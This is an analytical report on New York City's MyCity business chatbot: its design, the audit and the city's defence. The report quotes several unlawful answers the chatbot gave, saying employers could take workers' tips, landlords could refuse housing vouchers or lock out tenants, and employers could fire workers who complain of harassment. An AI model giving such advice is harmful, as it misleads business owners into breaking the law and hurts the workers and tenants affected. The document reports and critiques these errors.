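# New York City's MyCity business chatbot: its unlawful advice, the city's response and the question of liability

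## What the city built and what it promised

The MyCity chatbot was an AI tool that answered questions on New York City's official website. It was part of MyCity, an online portal for city services and benefits. The city introduced the chatbot in 2023 to help business owners learn which permits they needed and which rules applied to them. The city closed it in early 2026, after reporters had found it telling owners to do things the law forbids and auditors had found it still unreliable.

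Mayor Eric Adams announced MyCity in January 2022. That month he also signed an order putting the city's technology operations under a single agency, the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which took on the MyCity portal. The portal's first part, an online application for childcare assistance, opened in March 2023, according to the audit report on the MyCity system that the NYC Comptroller published in 2025. OTI shared work on the second part, for businesses, with the Department of Small Business Services (SBS), which helps small firms get started and deal with regulation. OTI managed the technology purchases and SBS supported the business content, according to SBS's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*.

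The New York City Council's *Local Law 94 of 2022* (2022) required the city, with effect from 1 November 2023, to provide a "one-stop shop" website where an owner could find and submit every city application needed to open and run a small business. The administration added the chatbot, which the law does not mention.

### The launch

Adams presented the MyCity Business site and its chatbot on 16 October 2023, at the same event as the city's AI Action Plan, a set of 37 steps for governing the use of AI across city agencies. The NYC Mayor's Office press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), listed inaccurate results among the risks of AI and said the city would develop a framework for evaluating AI tools. The city therefore released the chatbot before it had developed that framework. In a later follow-up audit, reported by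 Smart Cities Dive, the New York State Comptroller found that OTI had still not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy.

Sources give different dates for the chatbot's launch. The press release and the SBS report put the launch of the business site on 16 October, but the Comptroller's audit and OTI's own filings date the chatbot to September 2023. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer and head of OTI, also told the City Council in September 2024 that the business portal had launched "last September", according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). The chatbot may have been running on the site before the mayor announced it, which would fit both dates, but this is a guess. A Staten Island restaurant owner who spoke at the launch did say she was using the website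 every day.

By the time Fraser testified, more than 141,000 people had visited the business site and more than 19,000 had asked the chatbot a question.

### How a chatbot of this kind answers

The City of New York's *NYC Use Guidance* defines generative AI as any AI "whose primary function is to generate content". The MyCity chatbot uses a large language model, an AI system trained on a very large body of text. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the user's question and all the words so far. On its own, it does not look anything up. If its training text included a lot about American employment law, it will produce fluent sentences about employment law in New York, and many of them may be right. But a likely sentence can still be false. A fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources is usually called a hallucination.

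Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy, and a partial one. Software first finds relevant documents, and the language model then writes an answer from them. For a city business chatbot the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Before anyone asks anything, engineers cut the city's web pages into short passages and store them in a searchable index.
2. A café owner types a question, say, "Do I need a permit to put tables on the sidewalk?"
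3. Search software compares the question with the passages in the index, scores them for closeness in wording or meaning, and picks out the top few.
4. The program assembles one long text that the owner never sees. It contains standing instructions (for instance, to answer only from the passages supplied), then the passages, then the question.
5. The language model continues that text word by word. The continuation is the reply, and the program can add links to the pages it drew on.

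The model was trained before it was given the city's pages, and using them does not change it. For each question, the chatbot searches the pages again and adds the results to the model's input for that question only.

### What the city disclosed and what has to be inferred

That description probably fits the MyCity chatbot quite closely, but the city never published a full account of the design.

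When a reporter asked at the launch who had made the tool, Fraser said that an internal team had led the work with outside partners, and that the interface came "through Microsoft and their partnership with OpenAI", the company that makes ChatGPT, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). Most other information about the tool comes from a list that the city must publish every year of the "algorithmic tools" its agencies use. The entries are short, and Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* notes that critics call the list imperfect. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (OTI) runs the process and also had to report on its own chatbot. The chatbot's three entries are in OTI's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024), *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools Calendar Year 2024* (2025) and *Agency Compliance Reporting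 of Algorithmic Tools Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

| | Entry for 2023 | Entry for 2024 | Entry for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | ChatGPT 4-o | ChatGPT 4-o |
| Content | Business services, "MyCity Basics" | Same | Business services, articles from the 311 information line, a little on MyCity |
| Firms named | Microsoft, Nuvalence | Microsoft, EY | Microsoft, EY |
| Training data | "Proprietary to the vendor" | Same | Same |
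| Type of analysis or computation | Speech and language processing | Data generation | Ranking |

Microsoft supplied the model as a cloud service. Nuvalence, a technology firm, implemented the chatbot, but later entries list the consultancy EY instead; OTI gave no reason for the change. According to SBS, the city changed models twice between the first two entries, to GPT-4 Turbo in May 2024 and to GPT-4o in June. The chatbot that reporters tested in March 2024 was therefore still running on the oldest and weakest of the three models.

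OTI's reporting form asks for the type of data and its source, but the city's entry, "Training data is proprietary to the vendor", gives neither. The phrase can only sensibly refer to the text used to train the language model, which is separate from the city's business pages. Every answer therefore depended both on those pages, which the city had chosen and could read page by page, and on training data that it had not chosen and, judging by its own filings, could not or would not describe.

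The chatbot's use of retrieval is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Adams said at the launch that it pulled information from more than 2,000 business web pages. The 2023 entry describes its output as text "with references", and in the 2025 entry OTI mentioned the chatbot's "index", the usual name for the searchable store in the first step above. The switch to "Ranking" in the same entry also suits a search system, although it may only reflect how somebody filled in a form. Microsoft has described a similar product for another local government, Montgomery County's Monty 2.0, as retrieval-augmented generation. It pairs OpenAI models with a search service called Azure AI Search. In its 2025 report, OTI named Azure AI Search as a component of a photo-reporting feature in the 311 app, but for the chatbot it wrote only "Microsoft's Azure AI technology".

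Fraser told the Council that the city wanted its models "only updated with content that we wanted it to learn", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Taken literally, that would mean the city was training the model on its own material. He probably meant that staff controlled which pages went into the index, since all three entries leave training data to the vendor. The entries also omit how many passages the model received, what instructions came with them, and what was supposed to happen when the search found nothing useful. The accuracy of such a system largely depends on those settings.

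### The promise of accuracy

At the launch, Adams said people could trust the chatbot because the city had limited the sources it drew on. An AI that searches the entire internet may pick up misinformation, he said, but with limited sources the chatbot would "make sure the information we give you is the accurate and correct information". He expected to extend the same method to education, policing and children's services.

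Kevin Kim, the SBS commissioner, called the chatbot "your new executive assistant" and told owners they would never again have to go from page to page looking for information. He then asked it how to start a restaurant in New York City, and it listed the steps, the licenses and some links. In the press release, the city promised "actionable and trusted information", including on how to comply with codes and regulations and avoid fines. Meanwhile, the chatbot's own page carried a note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", according to a later joint article by the local news site THE CITY and The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom.

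Adams was partly right, because a system that retrieves passages only from city pages will not give the model passages from outside websites. But the model still writes the answer, and it also draws on everything it absorbed in training. A wrong answer can come from correct pages in several ways.

The search can pick the wrong passages, because the owner's words differ from the city's or because a rule is on one page and its exception on another. The pages also may not answer the question. Much of the business site existed to walk people through applications, and a page on how to get a license doesn't have to list everything the licensee is forbidden to do. If the passages don't settle a yes-or-no question, the model may still write "yes" or "no", since answers to such questions usually begin that way. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can drop a "not" or merge two rules.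 To illustrate how these risks combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds the right passage nine times in ten and the model reports it correctly nine times in ten. If an answer is right only when both steps succeed, and the failures are independent, about 81 answers in 100 will be right, even though every page in the index is accurate.

The pages could be out of date too. Local Law 94 gives an agency 30 days after a legal change takes effect to tell SBS about it. SBS then has another 30 days to update its printed or online guide for businesses, but the law sets no such deadline for the portal. Finally, these models usually choose among likely words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. OTI officials later conceded to the Comptroller's auditors that output from generative AI may not always be consistent.

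Kim's restaurant question was an easy test by this standard. It was broad, the city had pages written to answer it, and a slightly incomplete list of steps would have done no great harm. A question such as "Am I allowed to do this?" is harder, because one wrong word reverses the answer. Adams did expect that some questions would need a person. He said about 70 percent of calls to 311 were simple requests for information, which the chatbot could take while staff dealt with the rest. But a question about what the law permits looks like a simple request for information to the owner who types it, and the software treats it as one.

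Fraser told the Council that OTI had done substantial in-house testing before the launch, and also "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and said how they felt about its look and feel (citymeetings.nyc, *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities*, 2024). He reported a lot of positive feedback. However, user reactions are a poor check on legal accuracy, since people asking about the law were unlikely to know it well enough to spot errors.

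### "That can't happen to government"

Officials were still vouching for the chatbot in March 2024, the month The Markup published its investigation. At a panel that month, moderated by Ben Max of New York Law School's Center for New York City Law, Kim called the chatbot a "baby step" into AI and said it had "garnered trust", according to a recording THE CITY obtained. He also brought up Air Canada, which had faced a legal dispute after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said.

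He seems to have meant that such an error must not happen, rather than that it would not, because he next said that the city could not be in a situation where it lost that kind of trust "even one time". That was a very demanding standard for the city to set itself with a system that composes each reply afresh. None of OTI's three entries describes any check on a reply before the user saw it, and in the last of them OTI classed the chatbot as "fully autonomous".

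Rakesh Malhotra, a co-founder of Nuvalence, spoke on the same recording. He said that the question in every conversation with Kim's team had been "How do we get to yes?", and that concerns were something to work through without slowing down. He thought governments should roll out the technology judiciously "and also expect some bumps".

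## The answers that contradicted the law

Most of the evidence that the chatbot misstated the law comes from reporters who asked it questions a business owner might ask. The first published tests appeared on 29 March 2024 in The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, which THE CITY and Documented, a newsroom for the city's immigrant communities, also published. The reporters asked short, practical questions about whether buildings must accept housing vouchers, whether a boss can take a cut of the tips, and whether a restaurant can refuse cash. They got similar errors in other languages, which they did not name.

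The article described seven wrong answers. In each, the chatbot told a business it could do something that the law forbids or restricts.

### Tips, vouchers and cash

When asked "Can I take a cut of my worker's tips?", the chatbot said yes. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) includes the whole reply. The reply starts from a city page on payroll and tip reporting, repeats that employees who get $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and concludes that the employer may "therefore" take a portion. The linked page does not address whether employers may take tips.

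Section 196-d of the state Labor Law forbids an employer to "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" an employee receives. The New York State Senate's online text, *Section 196-D Gratuities*, has not been revised since September 2014. The section exempts some practices. An employer can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage, paying a lower wage because tips make up the difference, but the tips still belong to the worker. Waiters can share tips with busboys, and banquet halls can add a fixed percentage to the bill if they distribute it to employees. An owner who half remembered one of these exceptions might well have found the chatbot's answer plausible.

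The voucher questions concerned Section 8, a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent to a private landlord. The chatbot answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants with vouchers or other rental assistance. New York City landlords do have to accept them, with what The Markup called a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. Refusing a tenant because the rent would come from such assistance is known as source-of-income discrimination, which the city has banned since 2008, according to Quartz. The NYC Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the ban, lists vouchers among the protected forms of payment in *Source of income discrimination* and mentions Section 8 by name in a fact sheet.

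After the chatbot had closed, a state appeals court held a similar state law unconstitutional on 5 March 2026, according to Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement* (2026). The landlord in the case had argued that the inspections that come with Section 8 amounted to warrantless searches. New York's highest court reversed the ruling on 23 November, according to Brand's *New York's highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters* (2026). The city's ban is a separate law, and landlords were challenging that too by August, according to City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026). The chatbot's answer in March 2024 was wrong under the city's law regardless of these later cases.

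The chatbot replied that a restaurant could go cash-free and that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. The City Council had passed a law requiring stores to accept it in 2020, to protect customers without bank accounts. The requirement took effect on 19 November of that year, and stores cannot charge more for cash payments, according to city guidance quoted by Shibu in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*.

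### Lockouts, rents, schedules and funerals

Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid nonprofit Legal Services NYC, found two of the seven errors. She tried the chatbot after The Markup described its own results to her. It answered that a landlord could legally lock out a tenant, but a landlord cannot lock out anyone who has lived in the home for 30 days. It also answered that "there are no restrictions on the amount of rent" a landlord can charge, but the law restricts the rent for New York's many rent-stabilized apartments. The answer may have been closer to the truth for other apartments, but the chatbot did not distinguish between the two.

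The Markup reported the remaining two errors only briefly. The chatbot wrongly said that no regulations covered telling staff about schedule changes. It also suggested that a funeral business could conceal its prices, which the Federal Trade Commission has outlawed.

Three of these replies, on cash, rents and schedules, wrongly stated that no rule existed. An owner who reads that there are "no regulations" has no reason to look further, whereas even a garbled version of a rule would show that there is one to look up. The chatbot's page did suggest checking answers against the links provided, but The Markup found that many answers had no links.

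### What other testers found in April

The city left the chatbot online, and other people began testing it. On 3 April the Associated Press asked it new questions, which Offenhartz (2024) describes in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also said that businesses could put out their trash in black garbage bags and did not have to compost, contradicting two of the city's best-known waste programs. When the AP asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, the chatbot said yes, and recommended checking the extent of the damage and telling customers.

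The harassment answer was probably more dangerous than the cheese answer that coverage of these tests often led with, because an employer might have believed it. The city's Human Rights Law forbids retaliation against anyone who has opposed a practice the law bans or filed a complaint about one. Under the City of New York's *Title 8 Text of the Law*, the retaliation need not materially harm the worker. It only has to be reasonably likely to deter someone from complaining, and firing the worker far exceeds that threshold.

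*New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024) reported that a day later the chatbot was still giving the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had risen to $16 at the start of 2024. Shibu, writing for the business magazine *Entrepreneur*, got the same figure on 5 April, along with the same wrong answer on cash. Shibu also asked whether a business had to post the total price of an item, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot said no, although a law requiring this had taken effect that February. By then it was answering some of The Markup's original questions correctly.

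Readers sent in their own results. Patrick Tyrrell, a tenant attorney, asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if the landlord didn't make repairs, and got a flat "no". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that when the reporters entered Tyrrell's question twice in the same words, they got two answers that differed sharply from his. One included a statement that it came from an AI language model and "not a lawyer". The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system while they tested it. They also asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, and it answered yes, although the page by then told visitors not to use it that way.

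### Ten staff members and one question

Only one of these tests was repeated enough times to support a calculation. A Markup reporter had once received the right answer on housing vouchers. Ten staff members then separately asked the same question, and all ten got a wrong answer.

If the chatbot has a chance *p* of answering this question wrongly, and its ten answers were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is *p*¹⁰.

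| If the error rate for this question were | ten wrong answers out of ten would happen |
|---|---|
| 50% | about once in 1,000 tries |
| 70% | about 3% of the time |
| 74% | about 5% of the time |
| 80% | about 11% of the time |
| 90% | about 35% of the time |

Statisticians usually reject any error rate that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving *p*¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.74, so the test implies, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate of at least about 74 percent for this question. Counting the reporter's earlier right answer as an eleventh try lowers the bound to about 64 percent, but this estimate is less reliable because the reporter may have asked more than once.

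The ten answers were probably not fully independent, because all ten staff members used the same model with the same pages and instructions. If the search step returned the same passages every time, only the model's choice of words could vary. The ten answers would then measure the error rate of the system as it stood that day, and that rate could change as soon as somebody edited a page or an instruction. If the system reused a stored answer, ten tries would tell us little more than one.

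The test does not measure how often the chatbot was wrong across all the questions people asked. The staff members repeated a question that it was already known to get wrong, and reporters had picked the topics because a mistake would matter. Imagine a chatbot that always fails on 20 questions out of 1,000 and answers the rest correctly. If users ask all of them equally often, its error rate is 2 percent, but a reporter who repeats one of the 20 will see it fail every time. A chatbot that was wrong half the time could have produced the same published errors. To tell the two apart, a tester would need a random sample of real questions and someone qualified to mark the answers. OTI's spokesperson, Leslie Brown, replied that the chatbot had given "thousands of people" timely, accurate answers, but her statement included no error rate.

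### Why the answers were wrong

Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters's questions about what was causing the errors, Allen reported. Microsoft told the AP that it was working with the city to keep the answers "grounded on the city's official documentation", an aim that does not explain the errors. No public diagnosis has since established what caused them, and the published answers point to more than one cause.

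The chatbot may have made these errors because the relevant page was never in its index. According to its own page, it used information published by SBS, but several of the rules it got wrong belong to other bodies. The tip rule is in state labor law, the human rights commission enforces the voucher rule, and the funeral rule is federal. A missing page would fit the "no regulations" answers fairly well, because the search would find nothing about a rule and the model would then write that there wasn't one.

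Jonathan Soma, a professor of data journalism at Columbia University, went further in an interview that Nieman Lab republished. Soma had built a small chatbot on the same principle, loaded documents into it and got accurate answers about the rules for landlords. The city's chatbot had failed so many basic questions that Soma could not "imagine the documents were actually loaded". This was an outsider's guess, and at least some of the documents were probably there, since the chatbot's answer about tips named a real city page and repeated a rule about reporting them. Soma also thought the chatbot was "almost never right", but a list of its mistakes does not show how often it was wrong.

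The tip answer looks more like a failed search followed by a misreading. A page about reporting tips shares the words "tips", "employer" and "employee" with the question, so search software could easily rank it highly. The model then treated a duty to report tips as permission to take them. It is unknown whether the index contained a better page.

An outdated page or the model's older training text could explain a different group of errors. The $15 wage was correct until the end of 2023, cashless stores were legal until November 2020, and the surcharge law was only weeks old. Old information could not explain the errors on tips and vouchers, because those rules were years older than the chatbot.

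Quartz asked the chatbot about rental assistance and got the right answer, then asked about tips and got the wrong one. Random variation may also explain the different replies on rental assistance, but ten wrong answers out of ten suggest that something else made the model more likely to answer "no".

To decide between these causes, an engineer would check which passages the search returned for each question, but that record may no longer exist. According to the chatbot's page, the city would review questions to improve the answers but otherwise delete the data within 30 days.

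### Later tests of AI on civic questions

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of diagnosis on ten newer AI models that could search the web. They used 4,097 multiple-choice questions drawn from 576 government pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set. That is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question, so the scores don't show how well a city chatbot would do.

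The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3 percent right. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7 percent on a subset of 150 questions, where Gemini scored 77.3. The human group was small and drawn from the researchers' acquaintances, but the gap is wide. Average accuracy across the models fell from 65.6 percent on federal questions to 62.6 on state or provincial ones and 56.7 on local ones. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contains fewer local government pages. If so, city rules are among the subjects on which a model's memory is least reliable.

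To find out why answers failed, the researchers gave each model the correct page and asked again with search switched off. When a model then answered correctly, they checked its original search record. On average, the models had not searched in 34.5 percent of failures, and in another 37.6 percent they had searched but missed the right page. In most of the remaining cases, the model had found the right page the first time and still answered wrongly. A few failures persisted even with the page supplied. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, correctly restated the age rule for an Australian childcare subsidy and then picked the wrong option. The MyCity chatbot made a cruder mistake of the same sort with the "therefore" in its answer about tips.

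Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler setup that searched once, using the user's exact words, and passed the top three results to the model. Of the setups they tested, this is the closest to the MyCity chatbot's probable design, although it searched the web rather than a chosen set of city pages. It improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over no search. Letting the models decide when to search, reword the query and try again improved accuracy by ten points. So retrieval may add very little if the system can search only once.

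Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since those tests, so 78 percent may no longer be the limit. A stronger model might search more persistently, but if it can search only a closed index, it cannot find a rule that the index omits. It should then decline to answer, and models have been poor at this. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 questions about British government services and found that they seldom declined.

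## Disclaimers, audit and shutdown

On 2 April 2024, four days after The Markup published its investigation, a reporter asked Mayor Adams why the chatbot was still online. Adams objected to the phrase "so wrong" and said the chatbot was wrong "in some areas, and we've got to fix it", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. The city left the chatbot running for the rest of his term.

### The case for leaving it online

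Adams argued that developers can't find every fault in a laboratory because some appear only when the public starts using a system, and he wanted people to "kick the tires". This is true of chatbots, since city staff could not have listed in advance every question a business owner might ask or every way of wording it. Adams also accepted that a pilot can fail, and that a city may learn enough from it "to say you've got to take it down altogether".

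Maria Torres-Springer, the deputy mayor for housing, economic development and workforce, said the city had long dealt with small businesses through enforcement and fines and had left the process "a real mystery" to them. An owner who can't find a rule may well break it, so a chatbot that is usually right could prevent more violations than it causes. OTI had already said thousands of people had received accurate answers. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, said MapQuest, an early online map service, used to send drivers right when they should have gone left but was now "almost perfected".

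Whether this defence works depends on how often the chatbot was wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one. The chatbot does more good than harm if (1 − *e*)*b* is greater than *eh*. At an error rate of 5 percent, this holds if a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 15 percent, the limit is about 5.7 times. A right answer might save an owner an hour of searching, while a wrong one could cost a waiter months of tips. The city had published no error rate, so nobody outside it could make this calculation.

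Much of the harm would also fall on workers and tenants who had never used the chatbot. And the MapQuest comparison leaves out how people discover mistakes. A driver soon notices a wrong turn, but an employer who takes workers' tips on the chatbot's advice may not learn of the mistake until a worker complains, and until then has no reason to report it.

Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Her objection would not rule out every pilot; the city could have started with a small group of owners and had staff check each answer, for instance. Los Angeles had been more cautious. Its chief information officer, Ted Ross, said the city closely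 curated the content for its chatbots, which did not use large language models.

The Markup's original investigation, which HackerNoon later republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), had quoted two other critics before the press conference. Rosalind Black, the legal aid housing director who had found two of the errors, said the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately. Andrew Rigie heads the NYC Hospitality Alliance, which represents restaurants and bars, the kind of business the chatbot was meant to serve. He commended the city for trying to help and did not ask for the chatbot's removal, but he said that wrong legal information could make AI "a massive liability" and that the city had to fix the chatbot "asap".

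City Hall also criticized the reporting. Fabien Levy, the deputy mayor for communications, said many of the published questions had nothing to do with small business. When the reporter cited the question about schedule changes, Adams agreed it was a small business question. Lewis-Martin complained that the journalists had not brought their findings to the city first, but their article included a statement from OTI's spokesperson, so they had at least contacted the agency before publishing.

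### Stronger warnings

Torres-Springer pointed to a disclaimer on the site that warned users not to rely on the chatbot for legal advice. The city had strengthened that disclaimer only after the investigation appeared, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*. The city changed the page again before the chatbot closed.

| Date | How the page described the answers | What visitors had to do |
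|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" | Check answers against the links, as a suggestion |
| April 2024 | "a beta product" whose responses may be "inaccurate or incomplete" | "Always double-check"; not use responses "as legal or professional advice"; not enter sensitive information |
| January 2026 | "may occasionally produce inaccurate or incomplete content" | Ask only about city government; accept the chatbot's limitations before starting |

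The April wording gave much firmer instructions but described the risk more mildly. The part The Markup quoted does not include the words "harmful" or "biased". Offenhartz was still quoting the old note on 4 April, though, so it may have remained somewhere on the page.

The instruction to double-check everything also undercut the chatbot's purpose. Commissioner Kim had promised owners that they would no longer have to go from page to page, but they now had to do so to check its answers. Before the change, the site had described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", which gave owners little reason to doubt it.

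On the day of the press conference, the chatbot was still telling reporters that they could use it for professional business advice, probably because the warning was only on the web page around the chatbot. The warning could affect the language model's answers only if engineers also put it in the model's instructions or in the index.

### Fewer answers, and a Council hearing

The city also changed the chatbot itself. In April 2024, its staff or contractors did several rounds of "prompt tuning", rewording the standing instructions that the model receives with each question. The city installed two new language models in May and June. In August, according to the NYC Department of Small Business Services, staff or contractors added a more advanced way of classifying questions.

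Fraser, the head of OTI, told the City Council's Committee on Technology on 30 September 2024 that the chatbot now answered questions beyond its scope by saying they were "outside of the use case" and referring the person to the disclaimer. This was a sensible way to reduce wrong answers, but the chatbot would later turn away good questions too.

The committee's chair, Jennifer Gutiérrez, told Fraser that people had still been getting inaccurate information the week before on basic questions about how to get started or where to find a permit, which the city had built the chatbot to answer. Fraser replied that the newer model made better decisions about what to say. He said OTI had also looked up every time anyone had asked the questions in the press reports, and that apart from the reported cases they were "few and far in between", according to citymeetings.nyc.

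Fraser's reply may have meant that the chatbot had rarely answered those questions wrongly, which would be hard to reconcile with ten wrong answers out of ten on housing vouchers. Or he may have meant that few other people had asked them. In that case the errors had probably misled few owners, but the chatbot could still have been wrong nearly every time. citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* records Fraser confirming later in the hearing that OTI collected data on the accuracy of the answers, but he gave no figure in that exchange.

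Others at the hearing were blunter. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez testified that the city had "made a major error in releasing the MyCity chatbot" (Vikram, 2024, *citymeetings.nyc #14*). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, objected to private companies' role in the city's AI projects (Brennan, 2024, *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City’s Public AI Infrastructure Projects*).

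Fraser nevertheless presented the pilot as a success. He said in citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024) that the chatbot was a first test of whether software could take over simple requests from the 311 information line, and that it "seemed to work out very well for us". He wanted to extend it to everything 311 handles. In March 2025, OTI added 311's articles on general city services, such as parking, garbage collection and licensing.

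The wider scope does not seem to have attracted more users. More than 19,000 people used the chatbot in roughly its first year, or about 1,600 a month. In July and August 2025 it received about 1,100 questions a month, and the number of users may have been lower because one person can ask several questions. Publicity in spring 2024 probably inflated the earlier figure, since many visitors came to see the chatbot's mistakes.

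### The Comptroller's tests

City Comptroller Brad Lander, whose office audits city agencies, published the audit of MyCity on 30 December 2025. Only a small part of it covered the chatbot. The auditors asked the chatbot ordinary questions about city procedures, questions that journalists had reported it getting wrong, and inappropriate questions it should deflect. They also tested it in languages other than English. But they published only a few examples and no count of right and wrong answers, so their report does not show whether the chatbot still gave bad advice about tips or vouchers in 2025.

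The auditors' clearest example of inconsistency was a question about whether a restaurant could dispose of its trash "5 ft away from my property line". The chatbot first replied that it had no information and that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, although business trash is plainly one of those. When the auditors asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. The NYC Comptroller does not say whether that answer was correct.

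Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the ending to "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors feared that this would particularly affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. Neither the auditors nor OTI identified the cause, but the software that sorted questions to keep the chatbot on topic may have misclassified some of them.

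OTI's own records contained similar failures. One weekly report covered 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had left 23 of them unanswered. Those 23 included who the current mayor was and five questions about childcare, such as how to apply for it.

The auditors do not explain how OTI chose the 48 questions, so the 23 failures do not establish that the chatbot failed to answer half of all valid questions. At that summer's rate, the chatbot received about 250 questions a week. If the 48 were a week's suspected problem cases, 23 failures would be about 9 percent of that week's questions. If they were a random sample, the overall failure rate would be close to half.

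The auditors recommended structured testing known as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately probe an AI system for errors and weaknesses.

### OTI's reply

OTI answered in writing on 19 December and rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, most of which concerned MyCity as a whole. It said the audit team lacked the technical expertise to assess the program, though it welcomed a review of MyCity's priorities with the incoming administration. On the chatbot, its reply, which the NYC Comptroller printed in full, made several points:

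- The chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate week after week, had "nearly zero hallucinations", and drew negative feedback on about 2.25 percent of its responses. Elsewhere in the reply, OTI put accuracy at 95 to 99 percent.
- OTI already did red-teaming. Its staff also reviewed responses every week for accuracy, relevance and bias, adjusted the system when they found serious problems, and watched for spam, fraud and offensive use.
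- The auditors had relied on "isolated examples without proportional context" and exaggerated the gap between perfection and a need for improvement.
- Generative AI can answer the same question differently. OTI aimed for 100 percent accuracy, but getting there required continuous tuning and testing.
- The chatbot was still in beta while OTI assessed it. OTI had improved its security, accessibility and coverage, and was working on its reliability.

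The complaint about isolated examples is partly fair. Two different replies to one question show that the chatbot could be inconsistent, but not how often it was. The defence of OTI's testing is weaker. OTI attached a one-page summary of a 2023 test to its reply, but the auditors said the summary was too brief to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often testing took place.

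Weekly reviews are no substitute for a red team, because they cover only what users happened to ask. On its first day, a red team would ask about firing a pregnant employee. If one user question in 2,000 is on that subject, a week with 250 questions has only about a 12 percent chance of including one.

OTI and the auditors also disagreed about how quickly the chatbot should respond. In OTI's tests, the slowest tenth of responses to 311 questions took at least 12 to 16 seconds. The auditors applied a limit of 5 seconds, but OTI said that these were complex transactions, for which the limit was 50 seconds.

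### How satisfied were the users?

In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" 70 times. Fifty of those clicks were negative. The auditors reported 71 percent negative feedback, dividing 50 by the 70 clicks. Dividing 50 by the 2,200 questions gives 2.3 percent, in line with OTI's figure.

Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the share of users who were dissatisfied. The auditors' figure would match that share only if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to give feedback, and people with a complaint are usually more likely to give it. OTI's figure would match only if everyone who gave no feedback was satisfied.

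The true share of dissatisfied users depends on how many times more likely they were to click than satisfied users. There were 50 negative clicks and 20 positive ones, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Dividing 2.5 by that relative likelihood gives the overall ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users.

| If dissatisfied users were this many times as likely to click | this share of all users was dissatisfied |
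|---|---|
| 1 (the auditors' figure) | 71% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 107 (OTI's figure) | 2.3% |

A factor of 107 is hard to believe, so OTI's figure is probably much too low. The auditors' is probably too high.

Neither figure measures accuracy, because an owner wrongly told he may keep some of the tips could well click "thumbs up".

### How accurate were the answers?

OTI and the auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the accuracy rate. OTI divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded", while the auditors divided it by the larger number of questions asked. The auditors got weekly rates between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025.

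Suppose, using invented numbers, that people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them with a response, and staff mark 860 responses as accurate. OTI's method gives 860/900, or about 96 percent, and the auditors' gives 860/1,000, or 86 percent. The auditors were right to count the other 100 as failures if they were real questions that got no proper reply, but OTI was right to leave them out if they were greetings, spam or abandoned messages. Neither side said what the messages without a recorded response were.

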